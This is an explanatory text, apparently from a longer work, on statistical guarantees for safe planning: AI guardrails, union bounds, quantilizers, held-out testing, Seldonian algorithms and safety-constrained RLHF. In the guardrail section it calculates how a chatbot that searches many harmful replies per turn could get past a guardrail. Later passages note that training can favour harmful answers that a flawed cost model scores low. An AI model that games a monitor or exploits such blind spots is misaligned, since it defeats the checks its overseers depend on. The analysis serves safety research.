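Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would keep several competing theories to avoid overconfidence. LawZero wants to use it to evaluate the actions of other AI systems and block harmful ones.

The 2026 paper describes such a guardrail, but it now estimates harm by averaging over theories instead of using the worst plausible one. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with giving no answer. The paper's guarantee changes accordingly. It holds relative to the posterior, not the real world, and concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way. Bengio, Richardson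 and colleagues bound this chance by the product of two quantities that no one can calculate in practice: the share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss before training starts, and the factor by which training might increase that share.

They also warn that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. If fifty answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and these increases added together, a risk of 0.1% would become 13%. The developers would have to set a limit for the whole series.

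The paper uses a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why coordinated errors should be rare. To do severe harm to 100 users, the chatbot might need the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If the guardrail has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each reply, the chance that it misjudges all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

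The calculation also assumes that the chatbot doesn't choose its replies to get past the guardrail. Suppose it can try up to 1,000 different harmful replies at each turn until one passes, and the guardrail misjudges each with an independent probability of 1%. Although the errors are independent, the chatbot has about a 65% chance of finding a reply that passes at all 10,000 turns.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their analysis, along with harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. For approximation errors, they recommend conservative margins and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. They also suggest developing a way to estimate the size of the error, so the guardrail could tighten its threshold when its estimates are less reliable.

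## Safety margins and limits on search

The harm bound still holds after a search because it holds for every plan at once as long as the true theory stays on the list. A planner that estimates risk by simulation can get similar protection without a prior by using ordinary statistics to set a limit on its estimates that is stricter than the cap and accounts for the number of plans. It can also search less hard, so that it relies less on the estimates.

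### Confidence in one plan and in a million

Suppose the medicine distributor has a perfect simulator and only one schedule to test. The distributor simulates 299 winters and sees no shortage. If the schedule's true risk were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the distributor can be 95% confident that the schedule's risk is below the cap.

But that confidence applies only to a schedule picked before the test. If the distributor tested a million schedules that all had a true risk of 2%, about 2,400 would pass by luck.

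The *union bound* fixes this. It is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. If there are at most K unsafe plans, and each passes with probability at most δ/K, the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. If none passes, every accepted plan is safe, however the planner chooses among them.

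For a million schedules and a δ of 0.01, each unsafe schedule may have only a one in 100 million chance of passing. That sounds expensive, but long runs of luck are rare. A schedule with a risk above ε gets through N winters without a shortage with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the distributor needs K × (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

With a 1% cap, this gives 459 winters for one schedule and 1,833 for a million. Multiplying the number of schedules by another million adds only about 1,375 winters, because that number appears inside a logarithm.

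### A stricter limit on the simulated failure rate

If a planner rejects every plan that fails even once in simulation, it will reject many safe ones. James Luedtke and Shabbir Ahmed prove a more general result for finite lists in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, where the planner accepts a plan if it fails in at most a share L of the simulated runs, with L below ε.

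The proof starts with one unsafe plan. Its true failure rate is above ε, so to pass, its simulated rate must come out more than ε − L too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than exp(−2N(ε − L)²). Adding up over at most K unsafe plans gives

P(any unsafe plan passes) ≤ K × exp(−2N(ε − L)²),

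and this is at most δ if

N ≥ ln(K/δ) / (2(ε − L)²).

With a 1% cap, a limit L of 0.5%, a million plans and a δ of 0.01, the formula requires 368,414 runs per plan, about 200 times as many as when the planner allows no failures.

Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each run counts as 0 or 1 and so must allow for as much variance as a fair coin toss has. Failures with a probability of 1% have about a twenty-fifth of that variance. Chernoff's bound takes this into account and gives about 11,900 runs for the same limit and guarantee. The remaining factor of six or seven comes from having to distinguish a plan that fails 0.5% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time.

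All three designs keep the chance of accepting any unsafe schedule below 1%, but they treat safe schedules very differently:

| Limit on simulated failures | Runs per schedule | Schedule with a true risk of 0.1% passes | Schedule with a true risk of 0.4% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 1,833 | 16% of the time | 0.06% of the time |
| 0.5% (Chernoff) | 11,900 | almost always | about 95% of the time |
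| 0.5% (Hoeffding) | 368,414 | almost always | almost always |

In the earlier reserve stock example, where each three-day cut saves £150,000 and doubles the risk, a limit of 0.5% costs the distributor £150,000 compared with knowing the true risks. If the distributor allows no failures in testing, a schedule needs a true risk below about 0.006% to have a 90% chance of passing. That requires a reserve of about 32 days instead of ten, which costs about £1.1 million more. A long list of schedules reduces this loss. If 100,000 of the million schedules have a true risk of 0.5% and the distributor tests each one separately, about ten will pass by luck. These still respect the cap, so the distributor can take the cheapest.

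Luedtke and Ahmed concede that their formulas require far more runs than a planner usually needs. In their own experiments they ignored the formulas, tried various limits and sample sizes, and checked each solution afterwards.

### Lists too long to write down

The number of simulated winters required grows only with the logarithm of the number of schedules, so even enormous lists are manageable. If the distributor chooses one of ten reserve levels for each of forty hospitals, there are 10⁴⁰ possible schedules. The rule that allows no failures then requires 9,623 simulated winters, only about five times as many as for a million schedules. The distributor can use the same winters for every schedule, because the union bound doesn't need independence, and an optimization program can search for the cheapest schedule with no failures in any of them. The program doesn't have to find the cheapest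 one, since the guarantee covers every schedule that passes.

The union bound itself can't handle infinitely many plans, as when each reserve can take any value. For problems that are convex (roughly, where a blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable), Geng and Xie describe a *scenario approach* that replaces the logarithm of the number of plans with the number of quantities to choose, n. The planner takes the optimal plan among those that survive N simulated cases, with

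N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + n).

With forty adjustable reserves, a 1% cap and a δ of 0.01, this comes to 8,921 winters. The guarantee covers only the optimal plan, so a planner that stops early with a suboptimal one can't rely on it.

All these formulas deal only with sampling error, not with errors in the simulator itself.

### Three rules for a budget

Kim and Jang's point-estimate rule accepts a strategy whenever its estimated average cost is within the budget. They trace the rule's overruns to the optimizer's curse, and they tested it against two stricter rules. The margin rule accepts a strategy if its estimated average cost plus κ standard deviations is within the budget. The chance-constraint rule accepts it if the estimated probability of going over budget is at most ε. All three rules then select the accepted strategy with the best estimated outcome.

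Their guarantee for the chance-constraint rule uses the union bound. With n independent cost observations for each of K strategies, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that every accepted strategy has a true overrun probability of at most

ε + √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

The square root is an allowance for sampling error. To stay within ε itself, a planner can subtract this allowance from the limit, much as in Luedtke and Ahmed's method. With a margin of this kind, a longer list can be an advantage. When Kim and Jang lengthened a list of cancer treatments from 50 to 10,000, the allowance grew by only 30%. The chosen treatment's average cost never exceeded the budget, and the share of patients whose tumours it controlled rose from 86.1% to 90.0%.

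They tested the rules in five environments. Four let them calculate the true cost and outcome of every strategy: simulators of sepsis and tumour growth, a model built on intensive-care records, and a model of aircraft engine maintenance. They added random errors of 15% to the estimates and set ε at 20%. "Over budget" in these results means that the chosen strategy's true average cost exceeded the budget, and "outcome lost" is the shortfall in percentage points from the best strategy whose true average cost was within it:

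| Environment | Point estimate: over budget | Point estimate: outcome lost | Chance constraint: over budget | Chance constraint: outcome lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0% | 2.5 | 0.00% | 16.9 |
| Tumour growth | 15.2% | 0.5 | 0.02% | 11.1 |
| Intensive care | 7.3% | 3.5 | 0.00% | 14.9 |
| Engine maintenance | 5.3% | 0.4 | 0.21% | 9.5 |

The chance-constraint rule almost eliminates overruns here, but the comparison favors it. A strategy whose cost exceeds the budget at most 20% of the time usually has an average cost well below the budget, so the rule starts with a wide margin on average cost, the quantity in the table. Most of the loss in outcome comes from this stricter requirement, not from errors in the estimates. In the sepsis simulator, the loss was 14.3 points with no added error and 18.0 with random errors of 30%.

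The loss also depends heavily on the tolerance. At one sepsis budget, it was 46.4 points with a tolerance of 2%, 26.6 with 20%, 8.9 with 40% and 2.5 with 50%. But at 50%, the chosen strategy's average cost was over budget 19.4% of the time.

The margin rule did about as well as the chance-constraint rule when both had the same true probability of an overrun. Their outcomes differed by less than one point on average in three environments. In the maintenance model, the margin rule did 5.3 points better because of a single all-or-nothing choice at one budget. The size of a margin therefore seems to matter more than its form. The practical objection to the margin rule is that κ has no obvious meaning. A planner can decide to tolerate overruns 20% of the time, but has no comparable way to choose between margins of a quarter and half of a standard deviation.

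The fifth environment used real data from a trial of Drink Less, an app that helps people cut down on alcohol. The strategies were policies for sending each person notifications, with a budget of 15 notifications per person. The point-estimate rule led to an estimated 2.66 uses of the app per person, the chance-constraint rule 2.63 and the margin rule 2.28. The estimated chance of going over budget was 14.9%, 11.5% and 9.9% respectively, and it varied far more between resamples of the data under the point-estimate rule. The trial had only 349 participants, and simulation can't add more, so the allowance for 17 policies is about 10 percentage points. A tolerance of 20% therefore guarantees only that the chance of going over budget is at most about 30%.

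### How large an underestimate a margin withstands

The guarantee assumes that the cost observations come from the true distribution. When Kim and Jang lowered all the estimated costs in the sepsis simulator by 10%, the chance-constraint rule still never chose a strategy whose average cost was over budget. Its choice was over budget 0.7% of the time when the estimates were 30% too low, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%, so the protection broke down between 30% and 40%. In the intensive-care model, the rate was already 6.6% at 30%.

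Those errors were nearly the same for every strategy, and errors that differed between strategies caused much worse results. Kim and Jang fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to simulated treatment records based on the intensive-care data. It underestimated costs by only 5.3% on average, compared with 30% in the other test, but its errors ranged from 28% too low for four of the strategies to 79% too high for another. The chance-constraint rule then chose a strategy with an average cost over budget in 11.7% to 15.0% of its choices, and the true probability of an overrun reached 32.4%, despite the tolerance of 20%. The point-estimate rule chose an over-budget strategy more than nine times out of ten.

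A margin for model error therefore has to cover the largest underestimate of harm probability among the strategies the planner would most like to choose, and the average error is a poor guide to the size of that underestimate.

### Several estimates in one constraint

A constraint may rest on several uncertain estimates, and each of them needs its own allowance. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, consider a search for better medical treatments in which a new treatment may be worse than standard care in at most 5% of cases, beyond a small permitted difference. Nobody observes how a patient on the new treatment would have done under standard care, so the method estimates an upper limit for that result from past cases by conformal prediction. If this limit has a 1% chance of being too low, the search can't use the full 5%.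 It has to aim for

(5% − 1%) / (1 − 1%) ≈ 4%.

When a constraint contains several such estimates, the union bound adds their chances of error. If the permitted violation rate is 5%, the search must aim for about 1% when there are four estimates with an allowance of 1% each, and a fifth would use up the remaining tolerance. Smaller allowances would leave more of it, but an allowance of 0.1% requires at least 999 past cases and gives a more pessimistic limit. Avery and colleagues report that their method kept violations below the permitted rate in tests with a chemical reaction simulator and with film ratings. They warn that the method can become so cautious that it keeps returning to standard care.

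The same arithmetic applies when one cap covers several harms. Geng and Xie note that a planner can replace a joint limit with separate limits that add up to it. For the distributor, a 1% cap on the chance of a shortage at any of forty hospitals would become a 0.025% cap for each hospital. If a factory closure would hit all the hospitals at once, the chance of any shortage is also only 0.025%, and the distributor pays to make that chance forty times lower than it wanted. The distributor can avoid this by estimating the chance of any shortage directly.

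Adding plans requires far fewer extra runs than adding estimates or harms. The chance that an unsafe plan passes by luck falls quickly as runs are added, so the planner can divide δ among a million plans. The tolerance for harm is fixed, however, and dividing it among more estimates or harms shrinks each share proportionally.

### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

A planner can also reduce the optimizer's curse by considering fewer plans, provided it shortens the list without using the risk estimates. If it uses simulated runs to pick the ten most promising schedules out of a million, and then estimates their risk from the same runs, the union bound must still cover all million schedules.

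In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which limits the search without using risk estimates. It needs a base distribution, a way of drawing plans at random that people already consider acceptably safe, such as picking from the schedules experienced staff would write. The quantilizer ranks these plans by estimated benefit, keeps the top fraction q and draws one of them at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

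Let b(x) be the probability of plan x in the base distribution. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it draws each of them with probability b(x)/q and never draws the others. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If plan x has a true risk of p(x), then

expected risk = Σ p(x) × b(x)/q over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(x) × b(x) over all plans,

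and the last sum is the average risk of the base distribution. If staff schedules have an average true risk of 0.1% and q is 0.1, the expected risk is at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if all the risk in the base distribution comes from the most beneficial tenth of the plans.

The limit doesn't depend on the estimated risk p̂, so it holds however wrong the world model is, even if an agent has found loopholes in it, as long as the base distribution stays the same. The argument is close to the union bound. If the distributor draws ten staff schedules and takes the cheapest, the risk of that schedule can't exceed the sum of the ten risks, which averages 10 × 0.1% = 1%. If it draws a million, the bound is above 100% and no longer limits the risk.

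The distributor still has to know the average risk of the base distribution, but this is easier to estimate than the risk of the chosen plan because it is a single number that exists before the search, so an ordinary confidence bound works. Even so, showing with 99% confidence that this average is below 0.1% takes about 4,600 winters of staff schedules without a shortage, which no single distributor has.

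### Objections to quantilizers

The method's safety depends on the base distribution, and risk estimates based on records of human choices can be too low. Staff may have kept small reserves only when a supplier had told them that production was going well. Their lean schedules were safe in those winters, but a quantilizer that draws a lean schedule without the same information takes a greater risk than one would estimate from the records. A machine-learning model that imitates the staff also has its own errors, and it might give dangerous schedules a higher probability than the staff did.

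The limit also applies to the average risk, not to the risk of each choice. Suppose 1% of staff schedules have a true risk of 10% and the rest have none, so the average is 0.1%. If the risky schedules are all among the cheapest tenth, the quantilizer draws one of them 10% of the time. The expected risk is then 1%, which is within the limit, but one choice in ten has a risk ten times the cap.

Repeated choices weaken the limit further. If the distributor uses a quantilizer separately for suppliers, routes and reserves, a particular combination can become (1/q)³ times as likely as under the base distribution, or 1,000 times when q is 0.1. If a shortage requires a bad choice in all three and has a base risk of 0.1%, the limit on its probability rises to 100% and is no longer useful. Using one quantilizer to choose a complete schedule keeps the factor at ten, but the staff must then supply a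 base distribution for complete schedules.

The most obvious drawback of a quantilizer is the benefit it gives up. Suppose the savings from staff schedules are normally distributed with a standard deviation of £40,000, and the distributor knows them exactly. The best of a million schedules would save about £195,000 more than an average one, while a random draw from the top tenth would save about £70,000 more. The quantilizer loses almost two-thirds of the gain, even when the risk estimates are good.

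A planner with some confidence in its world model can use both methods. Suppose 90% of staff schedules have an estimated risk under the cap. The distributor discards the other 10% and draws from the cheapest ninth of those that remain, which is again a tenth of the base distribution. This removes some of the dangerous schedules if the estimates are informative, and keeps the expected risk to at most ten times that of the staff schedules even if they are worthless.

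## Testing the chosen plan on fresh evidence

Safety margins and limits on search take effect before the planner chooses a plan. The planner can also test the chosen plan on fresh evidence, meaning data that played no part in the choice. The estimate that helped the plan win tends to be too favourable, but a new estimate from fresh data avoids this bias because errors in that data had no influence on which plan won.

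### Why fresh data are unbiased

As in the argument for shrinkage, let D stand for everything that influenced the choice, so that given D, the chosen plan c is one fixed plan. If the planner then observes new trials of c that are independent of D, the share of them that end in harm satisfies

E[share of harmful trials | D] = p(c).

The new trials measure the chosen plan's risk directly, so the planner doesn't need a prior to calculate the expected risk, as with shrinkage. The number of plans the planner compared doesn't matter.

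In the medicine distributor's short test of twenty schedules, each with a true risk of 2%, those that passed had an average estimated risk of 0.77%. Another 200 simulated winters of the chosen schedule would, on average, give an estimate of 2%.

Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that assign treatments to people. The result holds even if the planner uses the characteristics of the people in the test data to design the rule, as long as it has no access to their treatments or outcomes.

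### The exact bound and the rule of three

An unbiased estimate can still be too low by luck, so the planner needs an upper limit on the risk. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson published the standard one in 1934. Suppose v of n independent trials end in harm. The limit is the highest risk at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely:

U = the largest r for which P(Bin(n, r) ≤ v) ≥ δ,

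where Bin(n, r) is the number of failures in n trials that each fail with probability r.

The limit is below the true risk p only if the number of failures is so small that, at risk p, the probability of seeing that many or fewer is below δ. The combined probability of all such counts is also below δ, so the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

If there are no failures, the formula becomes simple. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, so U solves (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, which gives

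U = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the limit is about 3/n. This is the "three over n" rule, or rule of three. These are the numbers of trials that show with 95% confidence that a plan respects its cap:

| Failures allowed | Trials for a cap of 1% | Trials for a cap of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million |
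| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10.5 million |

The planner has to pick a row before the test starts. If it began with the first row and moved down after each failure, it would give an unsafe plan several chances to pass.

Longer tests are less likely to reject safe plans. A schedule with a true risk of 0.3% passes the 299-winter test only 41% of the time, but the 1,049-winter test about 90% of the time. Plans just under the cap are much harder to confirm. A schedule with a true risk of 0.9% needs a test of about 27,000 winters to have a 50% chance of passing. Since a binding cap pushes the choice toward the limit, a planner that ignores the test while choosing will often pick a plan that is unlikely to pass.

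### Selected-Risk Calibration

Thind and colleagues apply held-out testing to a whole planning procedure, because developers often build a model once and then use it for many problems. Their method, Selected-Risk Calibration, tests a safety margin on decisions that the optimizer has actually returned. This avoids the flaw of conformal margins, which held for random inputs but often failed for the chosen ones. The procedure has five steps:

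1. Propose margins. The planner sets a target for how much objective value the margin may cost on average. It considers five shapes of margin, ranging from a constant to one that is proportional to the model's estimated error at each point. It adjusts the size of each on 100 problems until the cost is within 1% of the target.
2. Lock one. The planner solves 300 further problems with each shape, keeps the shape with the fewest violations, and makes no more changes.
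3. Solve 300 new problems with the locked margin.
4. Evaluate the true constraint at each of the 300 decisions and count the violations. A problem for which the solver finds no acceptable decision also counts as one.
5. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson limit on the violation rate. If it is at or below the target rate, certify the margin, and otherwise reject it.

The planner then uses the certified margin that worsens its objective least. If no margin is certified, it abstains. Step 3 must use new problems because the shape chosen in step 2 may have had few violations by luck.

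Thind and colleagues ran the procedure on the simulated methane reactor and Williams–Otto plant, with a target violation rate of 12%. They tested 40 margins and wanted at most a 5% chance of certifying any whose true violation rate was above the target, so they could allow each test only a 0.125% chance of error. With 300 problems, a margin then passes if it has at most 19 violations, compared with 26 if only one margin were tested at the 5% level.

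The binomial formula assumes that the probability of a violation is the same in every trial, but the test problems came in equal numbers from five families, and the probability could differ between families. The proof handles this with a 1956 theorem of Hoeffding's, which shows that for independent trials with a given average violation rate, such a low count is no more likely when the rates differ than when they are equal.

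In the tests, 28 margins passed and 12 failed. Thind and colleagues then checked 30 of the 40 on 200 more problems each. None of the 22 that had passed exceeded the target, and their highest violation rate was 5.0%. The eight that had failed all had violation rates above 12%, ranging from 13% to 20%, although 200 problems are too few to distinguish 13% reliably from 12%.

They also repeated the certification of all 40 margins with new problems, and only one margin's result changed. It had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. Its violation rate was 7% over all 800 problems in its three tests, so the second test probably rejected an acceptable margin.

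A separate study tested a more elaborate correction, fitted partly to the model's errors at decisions the optimizer had returned, against existing methods on the same budget. The correction led to no more violations than the existing methods in 57 of 62 comparisons. At the largest budget, its violation rate on the reactor was 7%, compared with 33% for C-MICL, a published method based on conformal margins. Extra data explain part of this difference, because C-MICL's rate fell to 12% when the researchers gave it the same additional points. On the Hanoi water network, where the original model was already very accurate, some simpler methods did slightly better than the new correction.

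This comparison left out the certification step, which the new correction would often have failed. At the smallest budget, the correction still had a 42% violation rate on the reactor.

Certifying one margin took 1,800 evaluations of the true constraint, 1,500 of them to choose among the five shapes. One run of the engineering simulators shows whether a decision breaks the constraint. For a risk cap, each evaluation would have to determine whether a schedule's true risk is above 1%, which takes at least 299 simulated winters even if no shortage occurs. At that rate, 1,800 evaluations would take more than half a million simulated winters.

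The distributor could avoid most of this work by testing each chosen schedule in a single new winter. If it did this for 299 planning problems and saw no shortage, it could be 95% confident that the chosen schedules have an average true risk below 1%, but it would not know how many of them exceed the cap.

### Seldonian algorithms

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues propose building a safety test into the learning algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A later version appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

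The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where a value above zero is unacceptable, and sets a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm a, which turns data D into a solution a(D), must then satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a risk cap, g would be the plan's true risk minus ε. The usual design splits the data in two, using one part to find a promising candidate and the other to calculate an upper limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". *AI Safety*, a University of Massachusetts website about the research, explains that this answer is necessary because users may ask for something impossible or provide too little data.

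In one experiment, algorithms predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from their entrance exams. Three standard algorithms overestimated men's grades relative to women's by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within the user's limit of 0.05 points.

Another experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes to adjust the insulin that a patient injects before meals. The new treatment was not allowed to make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it was under the patient's existing treatment. A standard algorithm often broke this limit, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. By the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

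*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate one that someone else's algorithm produced. A distributor that bought its schedules from another company could still test them, but the test would not make a rejected schedule safer.

### A safety test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply this design to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Developers commonly fine-tune these models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Chittepu and colleagues train two scoring models, a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmfulness.

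They then train the language model to earn a high reward while keeping

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the permitted average cost. K is deliberately large for two reasons. Training compares many versions of the language model on the same prompts, so the cost of the version it settles on is probably underestimated. A cautious candidate is also more likely to pass the test that follows.

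For the test, the finished model answers m prompts that played no part in its training. It passes if

average cost + t × standard deviation / √m ≤ τ,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. The guarantee assumes that the average cost is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for large m, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test.

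In 30 trials with a small model and a δ of 10%, every candidate passed and none exceeded the permitted cost on a large held-out dataset. With no failures in 30 trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, so the results barely support a rate below 10%. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this bound suggests because the training sets were resampled from the same data.

A second experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. It compared the new method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no final test. The new method stayed within all five cost limits tested, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. The experiment included only one trial per limit.

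The extra caution did not obviously make the answers less helpful. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated the new method's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. It rated the new method's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times.

The constraint limits the average cost, not the probability of a harmful answer. A language model could therefore satisfy it while giving a few very harmful answers, if the rest had low enough costs.

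### Choosing with the test in view

Bastani and colleagues go further and choose a policy partly for its chance of passing the later test. Like the model-free estimate in the refugee study, their test relies on people who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would have given them. If the policy differs greatly from past practice, there are few such people, and the estimate is too noisy to confirm an improvement.

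They therefore calculate which policies best trade off the expected improvement against the expected z-score (the estimated improvement divided by its standard error). The policy with the highest z-score stays close to past practice and changes the treatment probabilities most where the benefit is large and certain. The same calculation shows in advance whether a dataset is large enough to confirm any improvement.

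One study tried choosing a policy with the later test in view, using data from a trial of 22 text messages that encouraged about 680,000 pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. Choosing the message with the best predicted result for each person seemed to raise the vaccination rate by 20%, but on held-out data the gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. The policy chosen with the test in view had a similar gain, which was significant at the 95% level. Choosing this way finds policies whose real gains the test can detect, but it doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because the model's prediction for this policy was also much too optimistic.

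The study is about benefit, but the same approach works for a risk cap. Suppose the distributor in the reserve stock example can submit one schedule to the 1,049-winter test and must keep its 20-day reserve if the schedule fails:

| Reserve | True risk | Saving | Chance of passing | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 days | 0.2% | £150,000 | 98% | £147,000 |
| 14 days | 0.4% | £300,000 | 75% | £226,000 |
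| 11 days | 0.8% | £450,000 | 16% | £71,000 |

The 11-day reserve stays within the cap and saves the most, but the distributor does better by submitting the 14-day reserve. The distributor needs reasonably accurate risk estimates to work this out. If the estimates are wrong, it may submit the wrong schedule, but the test still limits the chance of accepting an unsafe one.

### Trying again after a failed test

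All these guarantees cover a fixed number of tests. If a plan fails, the planner may change it slightly and test again until one passes, which makes the test part of the selection.

A plan with a risk just above the cap passes a 95% test about 5% of the time. If the planner tests k such plans, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. The planner can prevent this inflation by fixing k in advance and allowing each test only a δ/k chance of error. The last column gives the length of a test that allows no shortages under a 1% cap:

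| Attempts | Chance that an unsafe plan passes | Winters per test to keep the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 5 | 23% | 459 |
| 10 | 40% | 528 |
| 20 | 64% | 597 |
| 100 | 99% | 757 |

Repeated testing is less likely to let a grossly unsafe plan through. A schedule with a true risk of 2% passes the 299-winter test only 0.24% of the time, so testing a hundred such schedules gives about a 21% chance that at least one passes.

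If the planner doesn't know how many attempts it will make, it can make each test stricter than the last. If attempt j is allowed a δ/(j(j + 1)) chance of error, the total chance of error stays below δ however many attempts the planner makes. The distributor would need 368 winters for the first attempt and 766 for the tenth.

Reusing the same test data is riskier, because the planner can adapt its next plan to that data. If it learns only that each plan failed, and stops at the first success, its sequence of proposals is fixed before the test, so dividing δ by the number of attempts is enough. If it sees which simulated winters caused the shortages, it can design a schedule that works in exactly those winters. The same problem arises when a developer reads the prompts a language model failed on, retrains the model, and tests it on those prompts again.

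A single, properly run test passes an unsafe plan at most 5% of the time, but that doesn't mean a plan that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose 95% of the schedules the distributor submits have a true risk of 1.1% and the other 5% have a true risk of 0.1%. About 3.7% of the riskier schedules and 74% of the safer ones pass the 299-winter test, so almost half of the schedules that pass are slightly over the cap.

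### Fresh runs of the same world model

New simulated runs remove sampling error but not model error. Suppose the distributor in the two-supplier example improved its schedule until the world model's estimated probability of harm was 0.1%. The schedule could pass a simulated test of any length even if the shared factory still closed one winter in ten.

The good results of Selected-Risk Calibration also depend on checking against something better than the learned model. Thind and colleagues treated the engineering simulators as the truth. At a real chemical plant, the simulator would be another model with its own errors.

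This weakness is clearer in the language-model experiment, which uses the same cost model to guide training, determine the result of the safety test and measure the failure rate in the 30 trials. If the cost model gives low costs to some kind of harmful answer, training can favour such answers and the test will accept them. New prompts would not reveal this. The GPT-4 comparison is a partial check because it uses a different judge.

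Only real outcomes can expose the world model's errors, and the 299-winter test would take 299 years. Records from 300 distributors in one winter would not replace it if the distributors all depended on the same weather and factories, since they would tend to have shortages together. Trying a plan out also exposes people to the risk being tested. Shorter records can still help check for large errors. For example, 29 independent winters without a shortage would rule out a risk of 10% with 95% confidence. The three million independent real trials needed for a cap of one in a million would not be feasible for most plans.

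### Certificates for many problems at once

Testing one plan puts an upper bound on that plan's risk. Selected-Risk Calibration instead bounds how often the planning procedure breaks the constraint over a distribution of problems, and individual plans can be far worse than the overall rate suggests. If five families of problems are equally common, a 12% violation rate could mean that the procedure fails on 60% of the problems in one family and never in the others. Thind and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate gives little information about each family, and that certifying the families separately would take more evaluations.

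The certificate doesn't limit the size of a violation either. With a certified violation rate of 12% under a 1% cap, it guarantees only that the average risk is at most about 13%.

Future problems must also resemble the tested ones. Thind and colleagues show that if the mix of problems changes, the violation rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If a tenth of next year's planning problems were of an entirely new kind, the limit would rise from 12% to as much as 22%. Changing the optimizer, or even the number of starting points it uses, can change the decisions and requires a new certificate.
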